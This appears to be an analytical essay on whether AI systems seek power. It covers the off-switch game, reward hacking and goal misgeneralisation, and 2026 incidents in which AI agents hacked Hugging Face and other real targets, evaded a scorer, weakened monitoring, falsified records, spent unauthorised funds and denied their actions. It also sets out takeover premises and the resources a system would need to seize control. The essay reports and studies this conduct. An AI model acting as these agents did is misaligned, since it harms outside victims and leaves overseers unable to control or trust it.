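In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a system has a reason not to disable its off switch. The system is considering an action but does not know whether a person would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to the person, who either allows it or switches the system off.

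Suppose the action is worth +10 to the system with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the person always judges correctly, they allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

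0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 10%, deferring to the person is worth 5. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the system does better by ignoring the person.

That tolerance for error shrinks as the system becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which the advantage of deferring disappears |
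|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the highest human error rate the system would accept equals its own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. A system that is 99% sure the action is good has almost no use for a human judge who is wrong one time in fifty. This would be reasonable if its confidence were justified, but a system that is wrongly 99% sure would ignore the person just as readily.

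The game also assumes that the system values what the person values and is uncertain only about what that is. This assumption does not hold for many self-taught systems. When a program calculates the reward, as in Go or in Absolute Zero's coding problems, the reward does not depend on the person's wishes. If such a system could plan around being switched off, it would have no reason to treat the person's decision as information, and the interruption would just be a loss of reward. The off-switch game therefore shows how a designer might build a system that accepts correction, but gives no reason to expect this from a system trained on a fixed score.

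### How training can produce the wrong goal

All these arguments take a system's goals as given. Those goals come from training, which can go wrong even when developers are careful.

In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that earned its reward by reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It stopped watering them and put a bucket over its head. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the top of the red brick when the system let go. The system stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

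Neither trick involves power over people. Reward hacking would lead a system to seek such power only if the easiest way to raise its score were to control the people who set or report it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an extreme example, in which a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

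Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the reward is right. The system learns to pursue something that accompanied the reward in training, and keeps pursuing it where it no longer leads to the reward. One agent learned to open chests with keys. In an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and in new surroundings it cut them down so fast that it destroyed the forest.

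The keys are a good example because they are useful only for opening chests, yet the agent had come to treat them as valuable in themselves. A system trained on thousands of tasks in which money, access or extra computing power helped could learn to pursue those for their own sake, even when its official task did not call for them. Nobody has shown this happening on a dangerous scale, but a system could come to seek power this way without reasoning that power would help it achieve its goals.

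Thorstad accepts that these failures happen but doubts that they would grow into a drive to disempower humanity. His examples come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He thinks a system that has learned from text covering most of human knowledge is unlikely to confuse keys with chests.

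This is a good objection to stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, but it is weaker evidence about motives. A model's answer to a hypothetical question does not show what it would do if bad behaviour earned a higher reward. Understanding what people want is also different from caring about it. A good poker player knows that the others at the table want to keep their money, and still tries to win it. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but thinks that anyone who expects AI to lack the motivation should have to argue for that view.

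### What changes without human examples?

Thorstad's reassurance depends on human text, which some developers hope to do without. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a "superlearner" that gains all its knowledge from its own experience. Its investors Huang and Lin describe a mind that is not a copy of the human one in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. They have a financial interest in making the project sound remarkable, but the aim matches Silver's published views. If the company succeeds, the system will start without the moral ideas that GPT-4o drew on when it refused to spread tumours.

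A self-taught system could learn about people by interacting with them. It would find out, for instance, that they react badly to pain and try to switch off machines that cause it. Whether it also learned to avoid causing pain would depend on its reward. If hurting people lowered its reward only when they noticed, it could keep its reward just as high by hiding the harm as by not causing any.

Imitating people also works as a crude safety limit. AlphaGo Zero, which did not learn from human games, found corner sequences that were new to professionals. In Go this was purely a benefit, because the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising way to win still counts. In most other activities the reward only approximates what people want, so more trial and error produces both more useful discoveries and more ways to score highly without doing what people want.

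On the other hand, a system trained without human text would not learn human drives from it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge the view that systems trained by reinforcement learning need not have anything like a human instinct for power. People evolved to care about status and survival, and their writing is full of ambition, revenge and machines that rebel. A system that had never read this writing would have no such stories to repeat, whereas the Absolute Zero model may have been repeating them when it wrote of outsmarting people.

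A game-playing system also seems to want nothing beyond its game, which the theorem explains quite well. AlphaGo Zero may have learned to keep its options open, but all of its options were moves on the board. Its world contained no engineers, electricity supply or off switch. If someone had cut the power mid-game, no move could have prevented it, and training never rewarded any version of the program for trying. Making it better at Go would not have changed this. Gallow raises a related possibility, which he sets aside for the sake of argument, that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want some random alternative.

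Whether a self-taught system would seek power over people depends more on whether the world it learns in contains people, and whether its reward depends on what they do over a long period, than on its being self-taught. Neither side is therefore right about self-taught systems in general. Silver and Sutton, for example, propose a fitness assistant whose reward is based on months of its owner's heart rate and sleep. It could raise that reward by helping the owner exercise, but also by persuading the owner to wear the sensor only when resting, or not to delete it, since deletion would end the reward. These are all ways of influencing a person, and they would be of little use to an assistant that planned only a minute ahead.

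Thorstad objects in his 2024 paper that arguments about power-seeking often treat AI systems as wise fools, clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against it. The theorems do rely on a very simple model of a mind, based on basic reinforcement learning. He adds that a system may come to think in much richer ways than its reward would suggest, as people have. A self-taught system clever enough to threaten people would probably understand them well. But it is hard to see what would make the system care about people without human examples or a reward that reflects human interests.

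### Does self-training make language models less safe?

Most of today's self-taught language models learned moral ideas from human text before they began to train themselves, and developers often train models to refuse harmful requests. Further self-training might gradually make models less likely to refuse such requests, a possibility researchers call safety drift.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards based only on the answer can miss disturbing reasoning, that majority votes can miss shared mistakes, and that both problems could grow from one round to the next. Research they cite suggests that models trained to be safe can still produce unsafe responses under some conditions, and self-play might make those responses more common. Outsiders could also slip harmful examples into the data, which self-play would repeat and amplify.

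They give some evidence that the scoring is easy to fool. They collected 150 examples in which a misleading feature, such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone, might sway a judge, and tested nine AI models of the kind that can act as judges in self-play. The models' average accuracies ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.5 for picking between two answers at random. A system trained against such a judge could raise its score more by writing longer or more confident answers than by writing better ones.

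Giving the judges explicit written criteria raised these averages substantially, to between 0.64 and 0.84, but even the best judge got about one example in six wrong. A system in training would keep returning to errors of this kind, because they let it gain reward without doing the task.

Yu and colleagues also report that two language models improved at mathematics for about three rounds of self-training. The smaller model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse, which the researchers attribute to errors building up in the models' own answers.

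These results show that self-training can reinforce mistakes, but they concern mathematics and judging. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether any model became more willing to cause harm or seek power as it trained itself. The results therefore suggest a plausible mechanism for safety drift but do not show how large that drift would be. Yu and colleagues propose rewarding sound reasoning as well as correct answers, penalising unsafe steps individually, and returning to an earlier version of the system when something suspicious enters the data. Each proposal would restore some of the supervision that self-training removes.

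### Can experience correct the reward?

Silver and Sutton propose letting user feedback adjust badly chosen rewards. If an assistant tried to lower a user's heart rate in ways that made the user miserable, the user's complaints would change its goal.

The off-switch game shows when this would help. A system that treats a complaint as information about what its owner wants has a reason to listen and to leave the owner free to object. If a system instead treats complaints only as a number to reduce, it has a reason to make complaining difficult or to keep the owner from noticing problems. The two systems might behave alike while they are weak, because they could do little to stop people complaining.

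Simulation might help to tell them apart. According to the news site The Decoder, Silver's plans centre on simulations that let agents predict the consequences of their actions. Before letting a capable agent deal with people, developers could also place it among weaker agents in a simulated world and watch whether it helps, ignores or exploits them. This would be far safer than finding out after release, and it would test behaviour directly instead of relying on the system's description of itself.

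But the agent that collected keys shows how such a test could mislead. It opened chests well in training, and its misplaced pursuit of keys became obvious only when keys were plentiful. Similarly, an agent might treat weaker agents kindly in a simulation because cooperation pays there. The test would need to include situations in which the agent could gain a great deal by exploiting the others and they could not harm it.

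## What have AI agents already done outside their instructions?

During 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, read private messages and took records from a government website, in ways nobody had asked for. Most of the known cases happened while developers were training or testing the agents, but a few involved products already in use. The best-documented case is a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. It is also the case most closely connected to learning by trial and error, because OpenAI, which developed the agents, traced part of their behaviour to what training had rewarded.

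### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

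Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some of those that reasoned longest tried increasingly risky methods.

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages on an internal service that all the agents could reach. More than 50 agents joined in within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged more than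 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others.

The investigators could follow much of this through the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that within four hours the agents had a general way of producing flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags for full marks. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, and wrote that the scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

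METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, as do Hugging Face's investigators, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR's explanation fits the attack better because most of the agents already had their flags, though METR also found agents with other reasons for joining.

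Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and copied a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). The agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network and by 19 July had full administrator access to one cluster of its computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

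The attack had largely died down before anyone at OpenAI noticed it. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the remaining runs, and the next day it connected them with the break-in, which had begun nine days earlier. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details its agents had used and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

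### What OpenAI missed

The agents began leaving each other messages on 12 May, during training. In late May an OpenAI team saw the messages and some forbidden internet access, but the people who handled later problems did not know how significant this was. California also alleges that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents searching for security flaws, and that OpenAI assumed this was part of the test. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the internal service they were using. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Almost ten weeks passed between the first message and the discovery of the attack.

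OpenAI had a system for monitoring chains of thought but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also ran the tests without the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models come with. When it added ChatGPT's instructions and software in a later experiment, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI produced both estimates in hindsight, and METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. Still, the estimates suggest that ordinary decisions about how to run a test made a large difference.

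### What training contributed

The July attack grew out of reward hacking. During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found agents increasingly searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software, but obtained the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. A scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, and so makes it more common. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a similar diagnosis from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

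OpenAI thinks the habit of leaving messages also came from training. It had trained some agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and others apparently did the same where OpenAI had not allowed it. Training produced more than its designers intended, but this did not require a system that had learned without human examples, since these agents were language models that had already learned from human writing.

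Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and login details that might be useful to the group. That looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale. Agents also recruited "sacrificial" colleagues who would end their own runs to try to reveal how the scorer worked. This fits the theory less well, because it is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to stay in operation.

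The moral ideas in human writing did affect the agents' behavior, but unreliably. Several agents read the messages and left, one calling the attack "clearly unethical". Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but it continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Thorstad's hope that language models will understand why they should not hurt people looks justified for some of these agents, but others carried on despite understanding.

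Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But they did try to falsify records of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts they studied, and all of these entries were small tests that were easy to notice. Their evidence was limited to about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read them. OpenAI also set the period they could examine and was able to remove confidential material, although METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

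### Anthropic's tests

Like OpenAI's tests, some of Anthropic's reached real victims. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it added a fourth case in September. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that in all four cases, Anthropic or its testers had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

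A model called Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but instead reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. Another model, Mythos 5, published harmful software that real computers installed (15 of them, according to Anadolu Agency). A research model got into accounts that had nothing to do with its test, then stopped. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered an outside system and read someone's personal information after trying and failing to abort.

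The Opus 4.7 case seems easier to explain than the Hugging Face attack, because the test required an attack and the testers mistakenly exposed a real company to it. It is still worrying that the model deleted records without finding out whose they were. But the Opus 4.7 case is weaker evidence of an agent deciding for itself what to do than 700 agents leaving their assigned tasks to attack a company not mentioned in the test.

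### Cases that came to light later

In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for programmers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). The agents had used it as a private message board for roughly two months (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under those rules.

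By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one, an agent doing a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Its chain of thought contained repeated questions about whether this was ethical. The AI model that graded the work did not consistently flag the behavior, and marked some of the responses correct. OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and changed how it grades them.

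In another case, on 26 June, an agent needed to make a payment to complete a test. It found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. On 6 October, one of the AI graders tried to upload false reports about an evaluation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI also said that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during their tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

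On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a case that its automatic monitoring did catch. During a training run on 17 October, an agent had to write a document about health and fitness priorities. Partway through, software replaced the agent's long working history with a summary, as is routine when an agent is running out of space. The summary was accurate, but the agent began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) reports that the agent then prepared scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

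The agent never ran the scripts, and no email was sent. But Schock (2026), in *OpenAI-Agent baute Skripte für heimliche Mail-Blindkopie*, reports that it called the recipient an "attacker" in its reasoning and carried on even after seeing its real task again. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, the agent may have been replaying an attack from a safety exercise. That would make the episode less sinister, but it would also show that safety training can have strange side effects.

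Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such cases there have been. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but made only 27 public. No court has tested the claims, and the alleged losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The company had already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

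### Agents from Google, Meta and xAI

In October the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave AI agents an impossible task. It asked them to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research group Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' login details and internal records, and some also posed as staff. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* gives this account, based on material from both organisations.

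Epoch AI responded by setting up a decoy and a "hotline" through which agents could write to its staff. In three hours it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy, 487 messages and more than 200 attempts to reach its records. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. The experiment shows what agents may do when people tell them never to stop, so it is a poor guide to what they do under normal instructions.

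Meta employees used the company's AI assistant, Muse, on their own devices. When Muse reminded one of them to answer a private message in the Signal app, the employee discovered that it had read their messages there. They said they had not given it access. More than two dozen internal posts at Meta described things Muse had done unprompted, according to Reuters reporting cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta called the access to Signal and the unprompted behaviour "isolated incidents" and blamed several of the actions on hallucinations, meaning false output stated as fact. Signal responded by blocking screenshots of its app, though its president said this would not block every means of access.

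In five days, two of xAI's Grok Bot assistants made 31 attempts to open company email, calendars and other services at NewCore, a security company. None succeeded, because NewCore's software blocks every request that a person does not approve within three minutes. An employee had told one of the assistants four times in an afternoon not to set up recurring tasks. It agreed, then started again the next morning, and later denied having done anything. xAI attributed the requests to a background feature that checks a user's apps, according to Cybernews' *Told four times to stop, Grok tried to open Gmail and Slack*. xAI now lets organisations turn the feature off, but leaves it on by default. So the bot was partly doing what xAI had designed it to do, even though its users had not agreed to it.

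### How often does this happen?

A list of incidents can't show how common they are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The increase could reflect worse behaviour, more agents in use, or more people looking for incidents after the news from Hugging Face.

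In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in controlled tests. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The models had used social engineering, manipulating people to get access or information. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One run could contain several actions, so these counts don't show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as likely to misbehave.

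The institute later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newer flagship model, in a fully simulated environment. According to The Next Web, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. The result therefore shows how the model behaves with few safeguards, and customers would normally have more protection. But OpenAI's agents were also running with reduced safeguards in July, so the test conditions are realistic for a developer's own laboratory.

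### How strong is the research evidence?

Before the summer of 2026, most of the evidence came from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. Risto Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 such studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They looked at eight properties that could help a system escape control: agency, autonomous replication (copying itself to other computers), goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness (knowing what it is and the situation it is in) and strategic deception.

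Each study was judged on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a model that gives a deceptive answer may be pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern that the prompt invited. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, so a persuasion test that uses only one kind of argument would do badly. External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

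Three of the researchers rated every study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. A study that failed on any of the three criteria counted as "speculative", whatever its result. Studies with milder problems could support rating a property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", and only studies that were mostly sound could support a rating of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

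No property was rated "highly plausible". Strategic deception, which had the broadest support with seven assessments, was rated weakly plausible, as were reward hacking, agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion and self-preservation. The evidence on autonomous replication was speculative because the only two studies had opposite results. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible because the strongest study found evidence against it. None of the 19 studies had high external validity.

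Overall, Uuk and colleagues call loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability, so loss of control could still be likely even though the evidence for it is weak. The researchers add that good evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous abilities, because no responsible scientist would test whether a system can copy itself across the real internet. They also acknowledge a bias that makes the evidence look stronger, because they chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than failures to find anything.

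The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were about a year newer. The complaint about artificial settings applies less to this attack, since the servers were real and their owner had not agreed to take part. The agents' motives are harder to establish, because OpenAI was not running a controlled experiment and investigators had to reconstruct them from what the agents wrote. The attack strengthens the evidence that agents will cheat and break rules to complete a task, but adds much less to the evidence that they try to preserve themselves or deceive people.

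### Did the agents "go rogue"?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned that people could lose control of AI, says this has already begun. In November he pointed out that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure as well as breaking into Hugging Face. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one people will get.

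Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it worked out what it could do. A reader of the investigator's essay similarly suggested that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped.

This explanation is probably right, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Under the theory of instrumental convergence, an agent doesn't need malice to seek access and resources, and here several hundred agents sought both for the sake of a test score.

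Others object to "rogue" because it shifts blame away from companies. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, compares an agent to a dog that bites someone. The owner cannot blame the dog for going rogue, because "It's your dog". California's attorney general likewise calls the attack the predictable result of an OpenAI culture that put growth ahead of safety. On this view, the main failure in July was that OpenAI gave very capable agents impossible tasks, removed many of their safeguards and overlooked the warnings.

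The two sides agree on more than their language suggests, since a company can be responsible for an AI agent it has lost control of. They differ over whether better security would be enough, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that ordinary safeguards can help a great deal. But on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent got out of its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, yet the run continued for two hours until people stepped in. Soon afterwards, OpenAI paused much of its work with its most capable models.

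The July attack counts as a loss of control under Uuk and colleagues' looser definition, because OpenAI could not reliably predict or steer its agents. It does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI could shut the runs down once it knew what was happening.

### Control of computers and control of people

The agents took control of computers belonging to two well-resourced technology companies and kept it for days without either company's permission. They worked as a group that nobody had organised, using skills that individual agents lacked. This is good reason to doubt that a sandbox alone will contain agents of this kind.

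The July agents were pursuing a score, and people were relevant to that goal mostly as the owners of useful machines. Hugging Face's security staff lost two weeks to the attack, so it did limit what some people could achieve. But the agents did not control the staff, because they were not directing what the staff did.

Some of the agents tried to influence people. Agents used social engineering in the British tests, and those in the Trajectory Labs experiment posed as Epoch AI's staff. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another told it not to. These were attempts to get a particular person to hand something over. Controlling what large numbers of people can choose or achieve would take far more, including some power over things they depend on. Russell gives the example of financial markets, where he thinks similar losses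 of control "could easily occur".

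## How could AI systems come to control people?

AI systems could seize power against their owners' wishes, influence what people believe and do, or gain power because people hand it to them. Each route takes several steps and fails if any step fails. Researchers have now run large experiments on persuasion. The case for the other two routes rests mostly on argument, with evidence for some of the steps.

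### Seizing power

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the seizure route as six premises about the world up to 2070. Carlsmith was then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at something that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and model the world well enough to represent how gaining power would affect those plans. The table gives his probability for each premise and the running product.

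| By 2070 | Probability if everything above is true | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
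| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces what humanity could ever achieve | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%.

Each probability applies only if the premises above it are true. The 40% for humanity losing power, for example, applies to a world where safe systems have proved hard to build, companies have released unsafe ones anyway, and those systems have already done as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. Someone who doubts that such capable systems will ever exist should lower the first number but not the fifth, because lowering both for the same reason would count the doubt twice.

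Carlsmith put little weight on the exact total, which ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10%. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* lists other people's assessments of the same premises, including a survey of 21 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three less likely.

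The main criticism of multiplying such numbers is that almost anything looks unlikely once it is divided into enough stages. Someone who cautiously gives each premise 50% ends up with 1.6% if there are six premises, but 12.5% if there are three. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls this the "multi-stage fallacy" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks people also fail to adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine the earlier ones coming true. If the first two predictions in a series came true as stated, whoever made them probably understood something important, and the later ones would deserve more trust. Survival may also require several things to go right, so a forecaster could make it look unlikely by multiplying those probabilities instead.

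Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require several separate things to happen. He had also tried a version with only three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the combined probability was still about 5%. This defence is weaker than it looks, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Soares gives the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, for a combined probability of 77%. Their estimates differ widely even with the same number of stages, mostly because they disagree about whether misaligned systems, once in use, would defeat humanity.

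Soares thinks a capable enough system could design microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. In his view, the main obstacle to building such machines is thinking well enough to work out how. Carlsmith finds such scenarios harder to describe without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking.

The fifth premise, the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it, is therefore the weakest. Carlsmith gives the third premise the same 40%, but the attack on Hugging Face has since shown that a developer can end up with agents that seek access nobody meant them to have. No comparable event has supported the fifth. An AI system trying to take power would face governments, companies and other AI systems, some of them working for people. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties, much as nuclear accidents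 led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power.

He also explains how that correction could fail. AI abilities might grow faster than people can learn from the failures. Careful companies might lose business to careless ones. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because trying to take power would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught.

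### What would a system need?

Carlsmith lists resources that would help an AI system take power. Four of them matter early on: money, computing power, human helpers and a way for the system to keep running outside its developer's machines.

A system could get money by stealing it, investing, or selling goods and services. In the nearest real case, an OpenAI agent paid for a test task from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. That falls far short of building up funds over months while banks and police look for the thief.

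More **computing power** would let a system run more copies of itself or train new systems. It could rent computers or break into them, but making its own chips would be slow and easy to notice, since a chip factory costs billions of dollars. The evidence for this route is stronger, because OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's own computers in July. However, a system would have to keep the computers to gain control this way, and the agents did not keep them once people noticed.

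**Human helpers.** A system without robots would need people to do physical work. It could get their help through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. Soares points out that someone with an internet connection can already hire people for physical jobs, including laboratory work, without meeting them. AI agents in British government tests have used social engineering, but a person who gives away a password has not agreed to work for an AI system and may not know one is involved.

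A system that exists only on its developer's machines stops when the developer turns them off. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) tests whether language models can copy themselves without human help. The copy has to run, keep running, and work on different kinds of computer. Models from several developers had serious problems, including losing track of earlier information and making poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

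The *SOCK* result dates from September 2025, which is old for this field. The second obstacle already looks smaller, because ten months later hundreds of agents divided up the work of an attack, though they were still running on OpenAI's machines. The four needs also depend on one another. For example, a copy of a large model is useless without specialised chips to run it, and getting those takes money, a helper or another break-in.

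### Changing people's minds

An AI system would have less need to break into anything if it could get people to serve its goals. To control people this way, it would have to reach them, change their minds, make the change last, and get them to act on it reliably enough that it could plan around their actions.

There is good evidence that AI can change minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further the other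 participants' opinions moved than the control group's.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

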